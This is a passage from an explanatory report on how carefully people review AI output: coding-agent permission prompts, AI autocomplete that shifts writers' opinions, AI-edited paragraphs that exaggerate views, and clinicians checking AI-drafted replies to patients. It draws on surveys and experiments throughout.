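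### What clicking through saves

Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly, which adds up to about 33 minutes. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and reading always reveals it, reading every prompt saves time on average only if a harmful command would take more than about 2.8 hours to fix. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold is about 28 hours. A programmer can therefore reasonably approve prompts unread on a backed-up hobby project, but probably not when the agent can reach a company's live database.

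Being interrupted may bother users more than reading the prompts, because they can't leave the agent to work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about prompts, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited attention.

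Other survey answers fit the rule less well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that was not significant. Developers on safety-critical systems, who have more reason to read prompts, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. So did people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

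### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks that most of the commands were probably safe, but that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. Users might have grown less careful between the two reports, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The figures also leave out people who had turned the prompts off, and the prompts were already off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

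Suppose a user rejects 300 of 10,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public API (the service through which other companies' software uses Claude) are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If that share is a rough guide to how many commands are dangerous, about 80 of the 10,000 would be. A perfect reviewer could reject all 80, along with 220 harmless commands they didn't want. Someone who rejected 300 at random, like the careless reviewer in the first section, would stop only two or three of the 80.

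More generally, if a share q of the commands is dangerous and the user rejects a share r, the miss rate must be at least

1 − r/q

whenever q is larger than r. If 10 percent of commands were dangerous and users rejected 3 percent, at least 70 percent of the dangerous ones would have got through. But if only 0.8 percent are dangerous, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent. Users' logs don't reveal which commands were dangerous, so to measure the miss rate researchers have to plant some themselves.

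### Why people send plans back

Claude Code can also write a plan before it edits any files, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it deals with things the user already has opinions about. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A shop owner who wants free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more can spot the mistake in a plan that sets the minimum at 60, even without knowing any commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also finds that plans and diffs give reviewers the most information, while the one-line commands in most prompts give them very little.

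Reading a plan can also take less time than reading each prompt. Reading 40 separate prompts at ten seconds each takes nearly seven minutes, so someone who spends three minutes on a plan that leads to the same 40 actions saves more than half the time.

However, the gap between 39 and 3 percent may have little to do with how carefully people review. The option for refusing a plan is "No, keep planning", and Anthropic's documentation presents it as the way to tell Claude what to change. A user who sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three, perhaps without finding anything dangerous. If 39 percent of plans need changing and only 3 percent of commands do, people who review both equally carefully would produce these figures. People who ask for a plan may also be those who most want to review it.

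Reading the plan carefully can't replace every later check. A plan to "remove old files" may be what the user wants, but the agent may still delete the wrong ones.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

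Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) blocked the command, a miss rate of 86.4 percent. Anthropic then switched most users by default to an automated check that had blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts, and these figures seem to show it happening. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason people missed it. (They may, of course, have brought the habit of clicking yes from their own work.)

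The decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the length of the sessions or the position of the command. If sessions lasted a fixed time, people who clicked without reading would have got through more prompts, and so could have made up more of the group that saw the command late. Suppose that careful testers block 25 percent of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty ones block none. If 68 percent of the testers who saw the command early were careful, but only 20 percent of those who saw it late, the rates would be 17 and 5 percent even if nobody's attention slipped. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to give everyone the same number of prompts and choose the position of the dangerous one at random.

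Even a real decline could come from a growing belief that the commands are safe rather than from tiredness. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous, and then sees only safe ones, should lower their estimate with each one. By a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next command is dangerous is 1/(n + 2) after n safe ones, or 14 percent after five and 2 percent after 50. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding experiment described something like this: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Rest would help a tired reviewer, but it would not change the mind of one who has concluded that the agent is safe.

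### How far the result carries over

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects. They would lose nothing if a command wiped a test environment that someone else had built, so under the decision rule they had little reason to read the prompt. Programmers whose own files were at risk might well have caught more. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually have a reason to be more careful than normal.

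It is also unclear how many of the testers would have recognised a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, readily accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

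Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers blocked safe commands. If they blocked 3 percent of those, like ordinary users, they were still about 4.5 times as likely to block the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the commands.

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 60 percent of those seven and allowed 94 percent of the actions that the task required. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be glad of, and 30 of the 34 allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 percent of the actions that went too far.

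The people in Yan's study had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts contained something to object to. Yan's results are therefore consistent with Anthropic's, but they show that people can review prompts one at a time without approving nearly everything.

### Reviewing less often

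Fewer prompts would save people some time and let agents work unattended. Anthropic found that setting in advance which files and websites the agent could reach cut prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. People might then read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Another group of 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Perhaps they felt their rules had already protected them. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

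Experienced users of Claude Code have moved away from approving each step. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the agent and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing information. This supervision is useful, but it can't prevent something the agent has already done, such as deleting a folder.

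How much protection people lose by giving up prompts depends on how well they were reading them. If a typical user would catch only 14 percent of dangerous commands, almost any reasonable replacement is an improvement. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose between the two, and those with the riskiest projects may have kept manual approval because of the risk.

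Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People can only follow that advice if they recognise which commands are high-stakes, but `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the script installs a package or erases a disk.

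## Autocomplete and AI revisions in writing

Programmers can run suggested code to see whether it works, but there is no similar test for a sentence in an email or an essay. If the sentence expresses an opinion, there may be no right answer to compare it with. People who write with AI therefore have to rely on their own reading to catch anything they don't mean.

Many email programs and word processors offer *inline completion*, which works much like the suggestions in a code editor. When the writer pauses, usually for a second or two, a possible continuation appears at the cursor, and the writer can accept it with Tab, edit it or keep typing. Other tools rewrite a finished draft or list changes that the writer can accept or reject.

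### The cost of reading a suggestion

People usually have to read a suggestion before they can reject it, so even a useless one takes up time. Suppose that reading a phrase and deciding about it takes r seconds, that accepting it saves s seconds of typing, and that the writer accepts a share a of the phrases. The average saving per phrase is

a × s − r

which is positive only if a is greater than r/s. If reading takes three seconds and accepting saves ten, the writer has to accept more than 30 percent of the phrases to come out ahead. At 20 percent, they lose a second per phrase on average, even though each phrase they accept saves them seven.

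Years before the current AI models, Quinn and Zhai (2016) tested word suggestions on phone keyboards in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*. People copied out text while suggestions appeared always, never, or only when they were likely enough to be right. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked the keyboard, but the longer they took on average. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) points out that phone users already have to look back and forth between the keyboard and their text, so a row of suggestions gives them a third place to look.

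People who are copying a text already know what it says, so suggestions can save them typing but can't give them ideas. When people compose their own text, suggestions can do both, so a tool that slows them down may still be worth using. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on screen. Seeing several phrases helped people come up with ideas but made them less efficient, and non-native English speakers benefited more from the extra phrases. Longer suggestions also had more influence on what people wrote. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016), in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, found that people treated single words as predictions of what they were about to type and phrases as proposals for what to say.

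In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how much time reading AI suggestions adds to essay writing. They analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People with autocomplete accepted about 31 percent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner than people without it (roughly 249 seconds compared with 269). If writing time depended only on the number of words typed, they would have saved 83 seconds instead of 20.

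Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. People without AI also paused while writing, and Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during those pauses. They conclude that people with AI spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions. But people may have spent some of that extra time planning the next sentence or waiting for a better suggestion, so the true figure could be lower.

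Yu and colleagues' chatbot users spent more than half of their time on the prompt, which inline completion doesn't require. Yet they saved 8 percent of their time, about the same share as the essay writers. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different and the essay tool used an old model, GPT-3.

### Opinions that moved towards the AI's

Suggestions can also change what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people that tested this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

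In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered an opinion survey that included unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

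People who used autocomplete were afterward almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments shown before writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that the tool works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. However, people with autocomplete saw the arguments repeatedly as they wrote, while people given the list saw them only once, so repetition and timing could explain some of the difference.

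In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance to measure how far each person's views moved. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the AI leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view," and the AI continued that it should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People with autocomplete again moved towards the AI's position, while those without it did not move.

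According to Science News, about three-quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. Some of them may have been right, since an average shift of half a point doesn't mean that everyone shifted.

The tool suggested arguments for only one side, and people who thought the suggestions were balanced had no reason to look for arguments on the other. Even so, someone who had never considered the constitutional argument might have found it convincing for good reasons. The researchers made the tool biased on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the experiments don't show how much ordinary autocomplete influences people or how long the effect lasts.

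### Warnings about bias

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who received no warning. In *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

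One possible reason is that a warning about bias gives a writer little to check. Many people do make the constitutional argument against the death penalty, so a writer who checked the sentence for errors might find none. To correct for the bias, the writer would have to think of the arguments the AI had left out. A warning after the essay is even less useful, because by then the writer has already argued the case for several minutes.

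Warnings can work better when a suggestion has a right answer. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with medical decisions. In the first, people followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers expressed the AI's error rate as how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right. So the failure of warnings about autocomplete does not show that warnings about AI are useless in general.

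### What acceptance rates leave out

In the first autocomplete experiment, roughly 30 percent of the people with the tool didn't accept a single word from it, but their opinions were still closer to the AI's than those of people who had written alone. A company that logged only acceptances would conclude that the tool had no effect on them. Acceptance rates can also overstate the tool's influence, because someone who accepts sentences they were about to type anyway has a high acceptance rate but hasn't changed their mind.

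The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to accept no suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest to begin with. They probably tended to disagree with the AI, a common reason for rejecting a suggestion, which would make the shift look smaller than it was. But the group may also have included confident supporters of testing who didn't need help, which would make the shift look larger.

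Saved effort can't explain why these people's opinions shifted. They typed every word themselves and spent time reading suggestions they didn't use, and one answer in an opinion survey is no easier to tick than another. Saved effort may well explain why other people accepted the AI's sentences, but something else must explain why those people later agreed with what the sentences said.

Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may also work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote. Finally, the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily when people answer the survey. The third explanation applies most readily to people who accepted no suggestions, though the other two could also apply if the suggestions changed what those people wrote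 in their own words. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to compare people who saw the suggestions with people who didn't. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, did this with 47 people who wrote about an O. Henry short story. They scored every answer for similarity to a fixed AI text, including answers by people who hadn't seen it. This matters because any two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote answers closer to it in wording and sentiment. But the AI's text contained no errors, so copying from it was not overreliance in the sense used here, and similarity scores can't show whether people had thought about what they borrowed.

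### How writers settle for a suggestion and build on it

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI that argued for or against it. The interviewer played back each session and stopped at particular suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. From these interviews, the researchers describe a three-step process they call *reactive writing*.

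The process starts when a suggestion captures the writer's attention. People often paused to plan a sentence, and the AI offered them one while they were planning. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one person said. "I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether the suggestion is acceptable, which is a lower standard than whether it is what they wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another said that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. Writers therefore accept suggestions partly because it saves effort and partly because they believe them. One writer took the polished sentences as a sign that their author knew the subject and, after reading the first four suggestions in full, began pressing Tab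 without reading to the end.

Finally, writers build on what they have accepted. They shorten the suggested sentence, replace a word or add an example from their own lives, but usually keep the main idea. One person accepted a general claim that social media connects people around the world, then supported it with their own experience. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. Most felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but being able to delete text didn't help them notice the ideas they might have had without the AI.

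The logs from the earlier experiment are consistent with this. For each suggestion people saw on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, they wrote about 4.4 more words on that topic, including almost two they typed themselves. A count of accepted text would therefore miss more than 40 percent of the additional words. But the AI continues whatever the writer has begun, so people who were already writing about loneliness would also have seen more suggestions about it. Better evidence comes from comparing the groups, because the researchers had assigned the tools at random. People with the critical tool wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI.

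Three of the 19 participants, however, found the suggestions mainly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, typed quickly to stop them from appearing. Another participant noticed that the AI was always positive and decided not to trust it. The interviews show how suggestions can influence writers but not how often they do, especially since ordinary tools don't promote one side of an argument so persistently.

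Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. This voluntary form of cognitive forcing should protect writers while they form their first ideas, but it can't stop them from preferring the AI's version afterwards.

### Approving a paragraph that overstates an opinion

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 adults in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals. For each proposal, they first rated how much they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the researchers told people to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

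People edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and most of their changes were small. They preferred the AI's version in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent. Someone can read a paragraph closely and find nothing to change, so an unedited paragraph doesn't prove that they deferred to the AI. Saved effort may explain why people edited so little, but it can't easily explain why they preferred the AI's version, because they had already written their own.

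A separate group of 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI than without it, and their writing seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves and found that the impressions were less accurate with AI, which suggests that AI was not simply bringing out opinions the writers had expressed badly.

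On average, writers gave AI an acceptability rating of 81 out of 100 for making their writing clearer, but only 35 for making their opinions seem more extreme. The researchers considered two explanations for why writers still approved the paragraphs. The writers may not have known that AI was exaggerating their views, or they may have accepted the exaggeration to get clearer writing.

To find out, the researchers showed disclaimers to most of a new group of 669 writers, who had to acknowledge them before editing and again before choosing a version. Some disclaimers warned that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some said that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and some said both. None reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of these effects is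 unlikely to explain the preference, which leaves the explanation that people knowingly give up accuracy for clarity.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. People can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice when it exaggerates their own opinion. A writer looking at one paragraph could easily miss a difference of 4.5 points that emerges from thousands of ratings. Moreover, when people who preferred the AI's version gave their reasons, 52 percent said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. People who thought they were giving up accuracy would be unlikely to say that. The disclaimer groups also had only about 150 to 185 writers each, so a change of up to about five percentage points in the editing rate would not have been statistically significant.

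The researchers' attempt to reduce the exaggeration further supports the trade-off. With another 769 writers, they sometimes had the AI write several paragraphs and chose the one likely to seem closest to the writer's own text in how extreme it was. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 49 percent of cases instead of 59. Readers also found these paragraphs less clear and confident than the AI's usual ones. Writers evidently like qualities that tend to accompany exaggeration, but they may not recognise the exaggeration itself. A more direct test would show writers how readers had rated both versions of their paragraph and then let them choose again.

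Writers may also benefit from the AI's version. In a game with real money, 802 readers could give the writer of each paragraph up to 20 pence, and they gave 1.56 pence more on average when AI had helped. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions most. The writer benefits from seeming more trustworthy, but readers bear any harm from misplaced trust.

### Giving a reason for each decision

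When a chatbot reviews a draft, it often lists several changes and offers to make them all. The writer can accept the whole list in a few words, but choosing among the changes means judging each one. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether students would choose more carefully if they had to explain their decisions.

Students in a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, and the AI model GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to each proposal. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions flawed. One cited an invented or misused theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. All the students saw a note saying that AI can make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each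 suggestion with a click, and another 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Clicking only | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The miss rate fell by 24 percentage points, while the rate of false corrections did not change significantly. The students who had to give reasons therefore became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just less willing to accept suggestions. By the odds comparison used earlier for Beck and colleagues' study, the odds of rejecting a flawed suggestion rose from about 2.3 to 8.8 times the odds of rejecting a sound one.

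The typing step in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such benefit, probably because it applied only to flagged figures. Here, students had to write something whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither choice let them avoid the work.

Making people decide on each suggestion separately was apparently not enough. A third group of 62 students could accept the whole list at once, and 32 percent did, almost the same share as among the students who had to click eight times to do so. Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit to having to give a reason. But writing also takes longer than clicking, and being asked for reasons may make students suspect that some suggestions are bad. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate these effects, though a general suspicion of the AI would probably have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too.

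The researchers report median times for two groups of students, but not how much time writing reasons added overall. Students who rejected at least one suggestion took 297 seconds if they had to write reasons and 121 if they only clicked. Those who accepted everything took 123 seconds with written reasons and 53 with clicks alone. Giving reasons more than doubled the median time in both groups, although the comparison is rough because the requirement also changed which students accepted everything.

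For the more selective students, the extra time was about 22 seconds per suggestion. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, and those who gave reasons accepted about one fewer on average, which seems worth three extra minutes. The benefit would be much smaller with an AI that made fewer mistakes. If only five suggestions in 100 were flawed and the miss rate fell by the same 24 points, giving reasons for all 100 would take an extra 37 minutes and prevent 1.2 bad changes, or about half an hour for each one. That might be worthwhile for a grant application but not for an ordinary email.

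Students often gave brief and weak reasons for accepting a flawed suggestion, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, for example that more evidence is always better, without considering whether the suggested evidence suited their proposal. Some repeated the AI-generated explanation that a change would improve the flow. The exercise was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write more.

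Students also rejected bad suggestions for reasons that had little to do with the flaw. Of those who turned down the invented or misused theory, 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. A few had checked whether the theory or its source existed, while others knew enough about learning research to be suspicious. A student who rejects a fabricated source only because it contradicts their argument may well accept the next one if it supports their argument.

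## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Doctors and nurses also edit AI-written prose when they answer patients' online messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153 percent more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020. Clinicians answer many of them outside working hours. A mistake in a reply about a symptom can put someone in danger, unlike a mistake in an essay about social media.

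### From a patient's message to a reply

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A patient writes to the clinic through an online portal. The records system, made by Epic in most pilots, sends the message to a language model, often with details such as the patient's age and medicines. The model's draft appears below the message. The clinician can click "Start with Draft" and edit the text before sending it, or "Start Blank Reply" to ignore it.

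Sending an AI draft unchanged is the quickest way to answer a patient, since it takes only a couple of clicks. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues found in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) that clinicians at a Dutch hospital typically spent 88 seconds writing when they started from a blank reply. Checking a draft properly can take just as long, because the clinician may have to open test results or look up a medicine. The hospital required clinicians to open a draft before sending it, but a clinician can open a draft without comparing it with the patient's record.

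*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at UC San Diego in which replies based on an AI draft ended with a statement that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The software added this statement by default, so it is not evidence that the doctor did either.

A missing warning in a draft is harder to notice than a wrong dose. The clinician can check a dose against the record, but when a warning is left out, every sentence may be true and nothing on the screen shows that something is missing. To notice the omission, the clinician has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, gives the same reason why reviewers may find omissions particularly difficult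 to identify.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation, described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, to test how well doctors catch such errors. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and failures to recognise a possible blood clot and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis.

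Diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin, can kill a patient who doesn't get to hospital in time. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so people can mistake it for a stomach bug, but it also causes thirst and frequent urination. In the simulation, a child had textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors dealt with the problem. A parent who received the unedited draft might have kept the child at home.

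PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Each faulty draft was sent unchanged by seven to nine doctors (35 to 45 percent).

Given these figures, at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, and at least six must have done so with the reply about the child. These doctors were evidently not just clicking "send", but they may have been improving the wording or checking for a different problem, like many of the programmers who missed hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. False statements got through easily too, and four errors are too few to show whether omissions are harder to catch.

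Afterwards, 80 percent of the doctors said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75 percent considered them safe to use. Doctors can judge their workload from experience, but not the drafts' safety, because they don't know about the errors they missed.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is possible, but more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, a higher rate than in many of the experiments on rare errors. The doctors also had little time to become complacent over 18 messages.

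The sample was small, so if 15 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 89 percent. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors had less reason to be careful than they would at work. Most importantly, no group answered the messages without drafts. Some doctors might have taken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft, and some might have given outdated vaccine advice from memory. The simulation therefore measures how often doctors missed errors in drafts, but not how many errors the drafts added.

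In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI's draft, or telling the AI what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw some automation bias. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. Nine doctors are too few to reliably estimate how much drafts change the error rate.

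### Few drafts used and little time saved

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that clinicians in hospital pilots rarely used AI-drafted replies to patients, nearly always had to edit those they did use, and did not consistently save time.

Two of the largest pilots took place at Stanford and at UCHealth in Colorado. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Stanford pilot, and *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the one at UCHealth. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the logs of 75 staff at NYU Langone Health in New York. The table compares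 these three with the Dutch pilot.

| Pilot | Use of drafts | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% of replies for which a draft was available | 12 s longer than before the pilot (not significant) |
| UCHealth | 12% of all drafts | Not timed |
| NYU Langone | 19% of replies | 331 s with a draft, 355 s from scratch |
| Dutch hospital | 58% of replies | 153 s with a draft, 157 s from scratch (not significant) |

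The Dutch hospital is less of an exception than it seems. Clinicians there started 529 of 919 replies from a draft, but they kept more than about a tenth of the draft's words in only 227, or 25 percent of all replies. The 153 seconds in the table refers to these 227 replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident.

Clinicians also seem to have edited the drafts more than the doctors in the simulation did. At UCHealth, only five of 43 doctors and other senior clinicians agreed that they rarely needed to make significant edits. Hu and colleagues cite another pilot in which clinicians used just 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. At UC San Diego, the AI drafted a reply telling a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the friendly first sentence, then explained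 that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

Physicians also edit AI drafts for reasons other than correcting errors. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study in which edits about clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

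In the Dutch study, the drafts saved so little time because clinicians spent longer reading before they replied. Those who used much of a draft typically took 53 seconds before starting their reply and 74 seconds writing it, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. The 19 extra seconds of reading exceeded the 14 seconds saved in writing, although the replies were also longer (54 words instead of 34). In a controlled study at UC San Diego, drafts increased reading time by 22 percent and reply length by 18 percent, with no significant change in writing time.

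Unused drafts take up time too. At NYU Langone, the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that staff never answered. Suppose 100 messages arrive, staff answer 20, and four of those answers start from a draft. Those four drafts save 24 seconds each, or 96 seconds in total. If staff spend one second on each of the other 96 drafts, they lose the 96 seconds they saved. Reading a draft in full takes much longer than a second. The researchers estimated that it more than doubles the time spent reading a message, as TechTarget reports in *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

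In *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, Overton (2026) describes a study in which clinicians replied faster when they used drafts, but adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround times overall and no drop in after-hours work. Comparisons between replies with and without drafts are unreliable, because clinicians probably choose drafts for the easier messages.

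Like the chatbot users in Yu and colleagues' experiments, clinicians may save effort without saving time. In a pilot at Stanford, clinicians' average rating of their task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion. But the average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which could hardly have lightened their work so much. Fewer than half of the participants answered both surveys, and there was no control group, so something else may explain the improvement.

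### What the Dartmouth study measured

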